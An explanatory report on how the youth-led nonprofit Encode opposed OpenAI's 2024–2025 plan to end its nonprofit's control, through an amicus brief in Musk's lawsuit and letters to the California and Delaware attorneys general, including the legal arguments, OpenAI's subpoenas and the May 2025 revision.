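# Encode's opposition to OpenAI's for-profit restructuring, 2024–2025

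## OpenAI's nonprofit structure, the plan to change it, and who could object

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end a charity's control over its business. A new for-profit company would run the business, and the charity would keep shares in it. Encode, a small youth-led nonprofit that works on AI policy, wanted the charity to stay in charge. It backed part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI with an amicus brief, an argument submitted to the court by someone outside the case. It later co-wrote letters asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan or change it. OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025 and completed a recapitalization, a reorganization of its ownership, on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity appoints every director of the reorganized company and can replace them at any time. Neither attorney general opposed the deal,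 and both obtained commitments from OpenAI in return.

### The 2019 structure

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a research lab and a Delaware charity, OpenAI, Inc., with no products or revenue. Not for Private Gain (2025), an April 2025 letter to the two attorneys general, quotes the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, which give its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". By artificial general intelligence (AGI) OpenAI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Both sides of the later dispute accepted that mission, and OpenAI (2025) repeated it in the opening lines of its counterclaims against Musk. The two sides disagreed over whether the nonprofit could pursue the mission without running the company.

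According to OpenAI (2024), donors gave the lab $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. By 2019 its leaders estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion, far more than they could raise in donations. In March of that year, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit governed it. The company was first called OpenAI LP and later OpenAI Global, LLC.

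In the structure OpenAI described on its website in 2023, the nonprofit wholly owned a manager entity, OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to control and govern the for-profit company. The for-profit company employed most of the staff and did the work. This gave the nonprofit management control, meaning its board could direct the company itself, while an ordinary majority shareholder can usually do little more than choose the directors. Investors and employees held their financial stakes in a separate holding company, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes.

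The nonprofit's control carried more weight because OpenAI's operating agreement, the contract that governs a limited liability company, put the mission ahead of the usual duty to pursue a return for investors. Not for Private Gain (2025), the coalition's follow-up letter of May 2025, reproduces the clause, under which the company's duties to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The Charter is OpenAI's public statement of the principles by which it pursues the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

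Several further provisions filled out the design:

- **Profit caps.** OpenAI's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so that a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. Everything above the cap went to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds.
- **Directors without a stake.** Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the company at any one time. Where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, payouts included, only directors without such an interest could vote.
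- **AGI itself.** Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, told senators that governing AGI technologies was explicitly a matter for the nonprofit. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a key investor, gave Microsoft no right to them.
- **The stop-and-assist commitment.** If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with that project and start helping it. In 2019 OpenAI added that it would merge with such an organization even if its investors then got nothing.

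Most start-ups would never reach a cap of 100 times the investment, but OpenAI was planning for the possibility that it would. If it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff, and most of the money would then go to the charity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that the structure as a whole kept the company focused on its long-term mission. Encode and its allies later quoted that testimony against him.

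OpenAI had not promised to keep all of this unchanged. It wrote in its 2019 announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", but also that it was committed to the mission "legally and personally" however the world evolved. Much of the argument in 2024 and 2025 was about which of these two statements covered nonprofit control. If control was one way of carrying out the mission, the board could replace it with a better one, but if it was the means by which the law held OpenAI to the mission, giving it up was more than a change of implementation.

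### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024, three months after Reuters first reported that a conversion was coming, OpenAI published its plan to turn the for-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and the OpenAI mission as its public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old company for shares in the new one, at a value that independent financial advisors would set. It would then hire its own leadership and staff and do charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". OpenAI said the nonprofit would be one of the best-resourced in history.

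OpenAI wanted to change its structure mainly to raise money. Major companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and OpenAI concluded that it again needed more capital than it had imagined. It wrote that investors were willing but, at this scale, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also said that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission" and made it hard for the nonprofit to do much beyond controlling the company.

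OpenAI was also under contractual pressure to restructure. In a court filing quoted in Not for Private Gain, it said that all its significant competitors could offer conventional equity to recruits and investors, and that its own recent investors had insisted on protection in case it failed to "simplify its capital structure". Some could take their money back with interest. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) put the deadline for restructuring at two years. In March 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank led a larger round with a tighter deadline. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of that year to collect the full $40 billion.

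These are serious reasons for changing the equity, but weaker ones for ending the nonprofit's control. The coalition pressed OpenAI on this point, arguing that an investor who dislikes a profit cap does not obviously need the nonprofit to give up control. OpenAI's remark about considering investors' interests does bear on control. The coalition answered that the board could already consider those interests when doing so served the mission, so the change would only free it to consider them when doing so did not serve the mission. OpenAI's May 2025 revision gave the coalition some support, since it removed the caps and kept a form of nonprofit control.

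### How a public benefit corporation differs from a charity

Despite its name, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a business. Section 362 of title 8 of the Delaware Code defines it as a for-profit corporation meant to produce one or more public benefits and to operate responsibly and sustainably. Its founding document, the certificate of incorporation, must name at least one specific benefit.

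Under section 365(a), the directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, with none ranked above the others. A charity's directors do not have to balance these interests. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) cites, the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe this fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care, to the nonprofit's purpose of benefiting humanity at large.

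PBC directors owe the public no comparable duty. Under Section 365(b), they owe no duty to a person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. The section also protects their decisions about how to balance competing interests, as long as those decisions are informed, disinterested and not such that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A PBC board would have firmer legal cover than the board of a conventional corporation whether it gave up revenue for the sake of safety or did the reverse.

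Under section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At the $300 billion valuation OpenAI had reached by April 2025, that stake would have been worth about $6 billion. Once a company's shares trade on a national exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough. Members of the public cannot sue. They also have little right to information, since section 366 requires a PBC to report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its stockholders. According to Not for Private Gain, there was still no reported case by May 2025 of shareholders enforcing a Delaware PBC's public purpose, more than a decade after the state created the form.

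These rules are defaults, and a company can write stricter terms into its certificate of incorporation. That option became important once OpenAI began to negotiate.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

A charity has no shareholders to police its board, and OpenAI's intended beneficiaries, "all of humanity," cannot collectively take it to court. American states give the job of overseeing charities to their attorneys general. Two had authority over OpenAI: Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters and charitable assets.

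Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains. Bonta's authority comes from California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. According to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, that authority covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, their compliance with their own articles, and the protection of their assets. Neither official had direct power over a PBC's commercial choices, but they could influence OpenAI's business because the nonprofit's board controlled it.

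Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, based on news reports. She wrote to OpenAI's lawyers asking to see the terms of any conversion before it took effect, so that charitable assets would not pass into private hands "without due consideration". OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, promised in reply that the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive "full value" for its stake. Axios was cautious about her leverage, noting that Delaware is known for regulating both nonprofits and companies lightly, and that legal experts thought OpenAI could find a way to restructure.

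The start of California's review is harder to date. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* describes a letter of 6 December 2024 in which Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin reminded OpenAI that its articles irrevocably dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose. He asked what those assets were worth and how OpenAI planned to transfer them. Bonta's office was already referring to an ongoing investigation. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, published in late October 2025, Bonta said the work had taken "the last year and a half". That would mean it began in spring 2024, before the press had reported any plan to convert.

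Both offices were hearing from other critics. Meta, a competitor, urged Bonta in December 2024 to stop the conversion, arguing that start-ups would learn to enjoy a charity's tax advantages until they became profitable. The consumer group Public Citizen had written repeatedly to both states after the nonprofit's board briefly fired Altman in 2023. It wanted OpenAI to give up its charitable status, and argued that any for-profit company that took control should pay a premium to a wholly separate charity, as Blue Cross of California had done in the 1990s when it gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Robert Weissman, the group's co-president, put the premium for OpenAI at $30 billion or more. Public Citizen was therefore willing to accept the change at a high enough price, while Encode opposed it at any price.

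### Encode

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) puts its staff at three. In October 2025, Revanur was still at college and not yet a full-time employee. In its court papers, Encode reported a network of more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel and vice president of state affairs, became one of its main voices on OpenAI.

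Encode had worked on deepfakes, children's online safety and automated weapons before it took up OpenAI's structure. It was best known for co-sponsoring SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to Encode (2024), the bill required the largest AI companies to take additional steps against catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, three months before OpenAI published its plan.

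Encode owned no shares in OpenAI and held no public office, so it had to persuade someone with power over the company. In the last days of 2024, the earliest opportunity was in a federal court in Oakland, where Musk had asked a judge to freeze the restructuring until his case was decided.

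## Encode's court brief: why control of OpenAI should not be sold

On 29 November 2024 Musk asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that freezes a situation until the court decides the case. He wanted to stop OpenAI from discouraging its investors from funding rivals such as his own company, xAI, and to bar overlaps between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft. He also wanted to stop the nonprofit from doing business with companies in which the defendants had a financial stake, and from converting to a for-profit enterprise or transferring its important assets.

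On 27 December, the day OpenAI published its plan, Encode asked to file an amicus brief supporting only the motion's request to block the conversion. That kept Encode out of the antitrust dispute. OpenAI and Microsoft had told the court that no agreement between them broke federal law, according to Law360's *Altman, Microsoft Downplay Market Power In Musk Injunction Move* (2024). Musk's side consented to Encode's brief. OpenAI and Microsoft did not, and Law360 lists a separate Microsoft opposition to Encode among the case filings. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief anyway.

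To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff normally has to show that he is likely to win, that he will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favors him, and that the order would serve the public interest. Encode wrote only about the public interest and offered no evidence about what Altman had promised Musk. Under the appeals court precedent Encode cited, the public interest counts when an injunction could affect people outside the case.

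### From AI safety to a price for control

Encode first argued that the public has an interest in safe AI. It noted that Altman had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It added that the court did not have to be convinced of that risk to recognize the public's interest, because people already faced algorithmic bias, disinformation and job losses. It cited a late-2023 Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned.

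Encode then argued that OpenAI's nonprofit had a legal duty to protect this interest. In its Charter, OpenAI describes its "primary fiduciary duty" as one to humanity. In Encode's view, Delaware law made this duty legally binding. It relied on *Oberly v. Kirby* and on *Gassis v. Corkery* (2014), in which a Delaware court read *Oberly* to mean that a charity's board owes fiduciary duties to the charity's beneficiaries. For OpenAI's nonprofit, the beneficiary is humanity. PBC directors owe the public no such duty, so Encode wrote that the duty to humanity "would evaporate" if a PBC took control.

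Encode named two safeguards that would be lost if the nonprofit sold control of OpenAI. The first was the stop-and-assist commitment. Encode asked how a company that had to seek a return for investors could legally stop competing with a rival and start helping it. The second was the board's power to cancel equity. Altman had written in an October 2022 text message that the capped-profit structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". OpenAI had published the message two weeks earlier, in a post about Musk's own past interest in a for-profit OpenAI. Encode argued that the nonprofit's board would not have this power after the restructuring.

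The point about canceling equity is the stronger of the two, because even a very large shareholder ordinarily has no power to cancel everyone else's shares. The stop-and-assist argument is overstated. Delaware law gives a PBC's directors wide protection when they put a public benefit ahead of revenue, so a PBC could keep the commitment if its board wanted to, though the nonprofit could no longer force it to.

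Encode then argued that the nonprofit would be selling a charitable asset, its control of every company in the OpenAI group, including those developing AGI. Charities may sell assets for a fair price, but Encode said that this one had no fair price, and cited OpenAI's own statements as evidence. The company warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. Altman had told *Wired* that AGI was "going to get built exactly once". Encode asked what, if OpenAI was right, a buyer could pay to compensate the nonprofit for giving up control of such a technology. The coalition's April 2025 letter to the attorneys general made the same point by comparing the plan to a nonprofit selling control of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs.

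Two well-known AI researchers backed the brief in a press release that Encode issued on 29 December. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made much the same argument about control. He said the board was giving up the ability to prevent OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk, and so "its own reason for existing". Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, objected instead that OpenAI had made safety promises and received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it abandon all that when it became inconvenient "sends a very bad message to other actors in the ecosystem". His objection would apply to any charity that took the benefits of its status and later dropped the obligations, so it does not depend on how powerful AGI will be.

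### Whether control has a price

Encode's "no price" argument depends on OpenAI's forecasts, and Encode introduced it with the words "Taking OpenAI at its word". OpenAI could not easily rebut the argument directly, because it would have had to tell a federal court that its warnings to investors were exaggerated. But a judge or an attorney general is free to doubt a company's predictions about its own product. If AGI proves enormously valuable but leaves money and markets in place, control over its developer has a price, and the question is whether the charity received it. Public Citizen argued on that basis when it asked for a premium.

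Altman's remark that AGI would be built "exactly once" also fits poorly with the stop-and-assist commitment, which Encode relied on in the same brief. OpenAI made that commitment because another project might come close to AGI first. If several developers are within reach of AGI, the nonprofit controls only one of them and has much less influence over what happens to society. That control might still be worth more than OpenAI could pay, but Encode would have needed a further argument to show it.

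The nonprofit's power to halt a project or cancel equity protects people only if its board is prepared to use it. The board's one dramatic use of its authority was to remove Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. Someone who concluded from this that the board could not really overrule the company might prefer a charity with a lot of money and no control over the company.

Encode's brief did not address that objection. Encode could have replied that the nonprofit may one day have a bolder board but will be unable to buy back control it has sold. This seems a good reason to keep a rarely used power, especially while nobody knows how dangerous the technology will be. But it supports putting a very high price on control rather than concluding that control is priceless.

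### Delaware's brief

Jennings also filed an amicus brief, which Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported on 2 January. She told the judge that she was conducting her own review. She cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, as Encode had, but took no position on the injunction. Her office was examining whether the deal fitted the nonprofit's charitable purpose, whether the directors were meeting their duties and, if the law required it, whether the price and the process were entirely fair. If she was not satisfied, she would ask OpenAI to change the terms or seek an injunction herself.

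Musk replied that Jennings's review was not enough, arguing that Delaware could not protect his interests or xAI's and had no special competence in federal law. But Jennings was the legal representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, so she had a better claim than either Musk or Encode to speak for the interest Encode had written about.

### The ruling of March 2025

OpenAI responded publicly to the injunction motion by saying that Musk "should be competing in the marketplace rather than the courtroom", according to The Star's *OpenAI fires back at Elon Musk bid to block for-profit conversion* (2024). Gonzalez Rogers was skeptical when she heard the motion in early February. Fortune (2025) reported that she called it a "stretch" to claim irreparable harm to Musk, described the case as "billionaires vs. billionaires", and asked why he had put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without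 a written contract. His lawyer answered that Musk and Altman's relationship had been "built on trust".

On 4 March 2025 she denied all four requests. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she treated the conversion as a question of whether Musk's donations of more than $44 million had created a charitable trust. Such a trust is a legal obligation to use the money only for the agreed charitable purpose. No contract or gift document set out any terms, so Musk relied mainly on emails. In September 2017 he had told OpenAI's founders that he would "no longer fund OpenAI until you have made a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

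The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence it had solicited Musk's money on these terms. She also noted evidence that Musk himself had considered making OpenAI a for-profit company. She found the emails "highly suggestive" but called his chance of winning on this claim a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, a strong showing on one part of the injunction test can make up for a weaker one on another, so an overwhelming public interest might have helped Musk in a close case. But Gonzalez Rogers held that the other factors were "derivative of, and dependent on, the first". If a trust existed, preventing a breach would serve the public and the balance of hardship would favor Musk. On her reasoning, the public interest arose only if the trust existed, so it could not make up for doubt about the trust.

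As a result, Encode's brief had little bearing on the decision, and the judge did not mention it in her order. Encode had based the board's duty on the nonprofit's charitable purpose, which binds the directors regardless of what Altman wrote to Musk. The judge came close to that argument when she looked at the nonprofit's founding documents, in which OpenAI described itself as "not organized for the private gain of any person". She accepted that the public would benefit from an injunction if the transfer put the nonprofit's charitable work at risk. But Musk claimed that OpenAI had breached a trust created by his own gifts, and Encode, as a friend of the court, could not add a claim to his lawsuit.

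Commentators disagreed about how good the result was for OpenAI. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School took the judge to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence. Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, also stressed that the judge had left the charitable trust question open for trial.

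Some supporters of nonprofit control went further and read the order as a signal that the conversion was wrong in itself. They thought the main obstacle was Musk's standing, or his right to bring the claim. The order only partly supports this reading. In a footnote, Gonzalez Rogers found Musk's standing sufficient for the motion because he was the donor whose gifts had allegedly created the trust. She doubted whether the trust existed. She agreed that "significant and irreparable harm" results when public money funds a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit, which is close to Hinton's complaint. But she wrote this while discussing one of the factors that she had just said depended on the trust's existence.

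OpenAI still had reason to worry, because the judge offered to try that claim in the fall of 2025, citing the public interest and the potential for harm from an unlawful conversion. She thought the full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028.

Former OpenAI employees later tried to file their own amicus brief against the restructuring, but the judge refused. She wrote that their brief contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues in the pending motions to dismiss. Encode had filed earlier, while the injunction, and therefore the public interest, was still at issue.

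### The trial

The trial began in spring 2026. In January, the judge had rejected a last attempt by OpenAI and Microsoft to avoid it, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported. OpenAI had already completed the recapitalization, so Musk asked the judge to undo it rather than prevent it. He also sought up to $134 billion in damages and the removal of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from their leadership roles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

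In an April 2026 filing about the remedies Musk wanted, OpenAI (2026) noted that four of his original 26 claims remained for trial. The court had dismissed the claims he brought on the nonprofit's behalf, ruling that he lacked standing. The trial would therefore be about what OpenAI owed Musk, and nobody in it was suing for the nonprofit or the public it served. OpenAI also reminded the judge that Musk, arguing for the injunction in 2024, had said OpenAI had "not received, and may never obtain, proper approvals" from the two attorneys general. Neither had opposed the deal since then.

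The May 2026 verdict was that Musk had brought his claims too late. It did not decide whether his donations had created a charitable trust or whether the restructuring had breached one. The lawsuit, which Encode had joined as a friend of the court, therefore ended without a decision on whether OpenAI's nonprofit could legally give up control.

### The subpoenas and Encode's funding

OpenAI had used the lawsuit to investigate its critics. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Encode received one as well. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests for documents, and the blogger thezvi transcribed them in *OpenAI #15*, a post sharply critical of the company.

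Six of the requests concerned Musk. OpenAI wanted to know whether he had helped to found Encode, given it money or coordinated with it, and what Encode knew about his $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI in February 2025. Some of these requests also covered Meta and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. In the other three, OpenAI asked for the identity of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates, for all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure, and for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". SB 53 is a California law that requires some AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. When the subpoenas arrived, the state had not yet enacted it and Encode was campaigning for it.

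Kwon defended the subpoenas in October, after Calvin described them publicly. He wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and had been quick to file in support of Musk, which "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to find out whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He called subpoenas routine once an outside group enters a lawsuit, and said lawyers usually request "all" documents at first and then negotiate the request down.

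In the posts that Kwon was answering, Calvin had already written that Musk did not fund Encode and that nobody there had ever spoken to him. Calvin also conceded that a subpoena limited to Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk might have been in good faith. He objected instead to the demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about a bill that would regulate the company. He believed OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

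Kwon's explanation is plausible for the requests about Musk but much weaker for the one about SB 53, even if OpenAI's lawyers expected to narrow it. Encode's amicus brief was also not the only trigger for the subpoenas. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that had received them. In posts reproduced by thezvi, Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on the April letter, pointed out that several of these groups had criticized the restructuring but filed nothing in the case. Kwon answered that such groups had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring and might have had his support. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit.

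Encode had already stated in its brief that no party's lawyers had written any part of it, and that only Encode and its counsel had contributed money to pay for it. Neither that statement nor Calvin's denial about Musk rules out other donors to Encode's general budget. OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary raised the question of other funding, telling The Decoder that the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held equity in its competitors. OpenAI has offered little evidence that Encode was acting for Musk or any other rival, and Encode's decision to support only one part of Musk's motion counts against the idea.

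The court also grew uneasy about how much OpenAI was asking for. At the end of August, a magistrate judge blocked further discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence, into Musk's bid and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). That ruling did not decide whether OpenAI could obtain the names of Encode's donors, and no later ruling was needed. Encode objected to the subpoenas and handed over no documents, and according to Calvin, OpenAI never replied. In October, Kwon wrote that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered but that discovery had closed.

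## The letters to the attorneys general: control as an enforceable duty

Encode had told the federal court that the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe a duty to humanity, but Musk's lawsuit was based on his own donations. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce the directors' duty themselves. On 17 April 2025 Encode and its allies sent them a 25-page letter, "Not for Private Gain", asking them to stop the restructuring. The group delivered it to OpenAI's board on the evening of 22 April, as NBC DFW reported, and published it the next day.

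Page Hedley, Sunny Gandhi and Tyler Whitmer wrote most of the letter, according to Obsolete, a newsletter whose author was then a reporter in residence at the Omidyar Network, one of Encode's funders. Hedley was a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, Gandhi was Encode's political director, and Whitmer was the founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Calvin signed for Encode too. The other signatories included nine more former OpenAI employees, Hinton and Russell, the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who had written a book on public benefit corporations.

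In court, Encode had filed alone and in support of one of OpenAI's competitors. Now it was part of a coalition that included former insiders and corporate law scholars and had no connection to Musk. Hinton said he was glad of an effort "to hold OpenAI to its mission that does not involve Elon Musk". The distance from Musk was useful because Bonta's office had refused that same week to let him sue OpenAI in California's name, noting his personal and financial interests through xAI.

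The coalition also wanted something different from other petitioners. On 9 April, more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups had asked Bonta to halt the plan, focusing on fair payment for the nonprofit's assets. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, contrasted that petition with the coalition's letter, whose signatories asked whether giving up control could serve the mission at all. They repeated Encode's argument that no price could make up for losing control.

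### The six safeguards

The coalition based its case on six safeguards in the existing structure, most of which Altman had described to the Senate in 2023. The table shows how the coalition assessed the December 2024 plan and how it reassessed the plan after OpenAI revised it in May.

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | Yes | No | No by default |
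| Leaders owe a duty to the charitable purpose that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the excess | Yes | Rumored no | No |
| A majority of the board is independent | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| The stop-and-assist commitment applies | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

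The coalition's arguments were strongest on the ranking of profit and the enforceable duty, because Delaware's PBC statute determines both unless a company adopts stricter terms. *Not for Private Gain* added that shareholders, the only people who could sue a PBC's directors, would have strong financial reasons to push for higher returns.

The coalition had less evidence on the other safeguards. It relied on press reports that recent investors had made their money conditional on removing the profit caps. Reports conflicted over whether Altman would receive a stake in the new company, and he denied a rumor that he would get 7%. On AGI, the coalition pointed out that the nonprofit could currently use it however would most benefit humanity, for example by subsidizing access or transferring control to a government body. A PBC would presumably own AGI for itself and its investors. It might promise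 to keep the stop-and-assist commitment, but it could later drop that promise without a reason connected to the mission.

The "unknown" entries show how little OpenAI had disclosed, but not that it meant to abandon those safeguards. OpenAI could have answered much of this part of the case by publishing its terms.

### Thirteen questions and a stronger board

The coalition asked the attorneys general to obtain those terms and the reasoning behind them. Four of its thirteen questions were about the board's reasons for restructuring, two about directors' personal interests, and seven about the new company. The most awkward question for Altman was why the safeguards he had praised to the Senate in May 2023 had become obstacles by September 2024.

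The coalition asked whether the board had formally approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring, and what the board knew at the time. If the board had approved the round, it could hardly judge later with an open mind whether restructuring served the mission, because refusing could mean returning billions of dollars. The coalition also asked who would have recourse if the PBC did something "clearly deleterious to humanity", and whether OpenAI believed humanity would be in jeopardy if a competitor built AGI first.

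It also asked the attorneys general to halt the plan and keep the nonprofit in control. It added that this would not be enough, since the existing safeguards had not stopped OpenAI's management from trying to remove them. It asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and to make sure that most directors had no personal interest in the company. It also called for the board to have relevant expertise, its own staff and budget, and prompt answers from management, and for the attorneys general or an independent body to oversee the changes.

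These requests addressed a weakness in Encode's court brief, which defended the board's powers but did not discuss whether the board would use them. The coalition also asked for a board with the "will to push back against management," but an attorney general can't provide that as easily as independence and a budget.

### Whether competitiveness justifies giving up control

OpenAI argued that it needed conventional equity to compete for investors and staff. The coalition accepted that this "might be a relevant factor", but replied that OpenAI's charitable purpose was not to make money, win market share or even build AGI. Greg Brockman had said in 2019 that "the true mission is for AGI to go well for humanity", and under the Charter OpenAI would count its mission as fulfilled if it helped others achieve that. A change that made OpenAI more likely to build AGI could therefore still be bad for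 the mission.

OpenAI had a reasonable answer in the same Charter, which commits it to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. A charity has little influence over AGI if the company it controls has fallen far behind. OpenAI's lawyers made this case at length in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which they sent to Bonta on 15 May. It answered the 9 April petition from the California groups, not the letter Encode had signed, but the argument applies to both. The lawyers wrote that xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google had committed $75 billion. They argued that if OpenAI could not keep up, AGI might end up in the hands of a few people and companies with no charitable mission.

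The coalition had anticipated this argument in April. It said OpenAI was assuming that humanity would be better off if OpenAI reached AGI before its rivals, which the coalition doubted because of the company's record. It cited reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests, broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team, and lobbied privately against regulation it supported in public. The coalition argued that OpenAI differed from its competitors mainly in its legal duty to humanity, which the plan would remove.

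This record could equally be evidence that nonprofit control did not work. The coalition answered that the duty at least gave the attorneys general something to enforce, and that they should enforce it. That is a fair legal reply, although the duty was already in force when OpenAI did all of these things.

The coalition also expected OpenAI to argue that an American company had to build AGI before a Chinese one. It pointed out that other American companies were at the frontier, and that a charity could give its computing power, staff and intellectual property to one of them or to the US government. This may be legal, but it would be very hard to do. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed Altman when the board fired him in 2023, and staff ordered to help a rival could leave.

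The two sides also disagreed about how much the old structure held back fundraising. Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago finance scholar who signed the letter, wrote that a cap of 100 times the investment "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds". OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the structure. OpenAI still raised more than $46 billion between October 2024 and April 2025, by Obsolete's count, though most of that money reportedly depended on the restructuring.

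In a footnote, the coalition conceded that a commercial enterprise could in principle build AGI responsibly. It objected that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard, had repeatedly benefited from doing so, and now wanted to abandon that standard under the pressure its structure was meant to withstand. The concession narrows the argument but makes it harder to rebut. When Goldman asked OpenAI about the letter, a spokesperson said that the new company would be a PBC like Anthropic and xAI, "except that they do not support a nonprofit". But the coalition was asking the attorneys general to hold OpenAI to the promises it had made as a charity.

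### OpenAI's change of plan

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The for-profit company would still become a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder, and would drop its profit caps. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

Altman told reporters it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company", but that the new plan was "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise", according to O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. This was a significant admission because OpenAI had presented its December plan as a response to its need for capital. SoftBank also seemed content. Its finance chief said that from the company's perspective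 "nothing has really changed", according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. The coalition could take this as evidence that investors had never needed the nonprofit to give up control, but it could also mean that the nonprofit control OpenAI was keeping was too weak to worry them.

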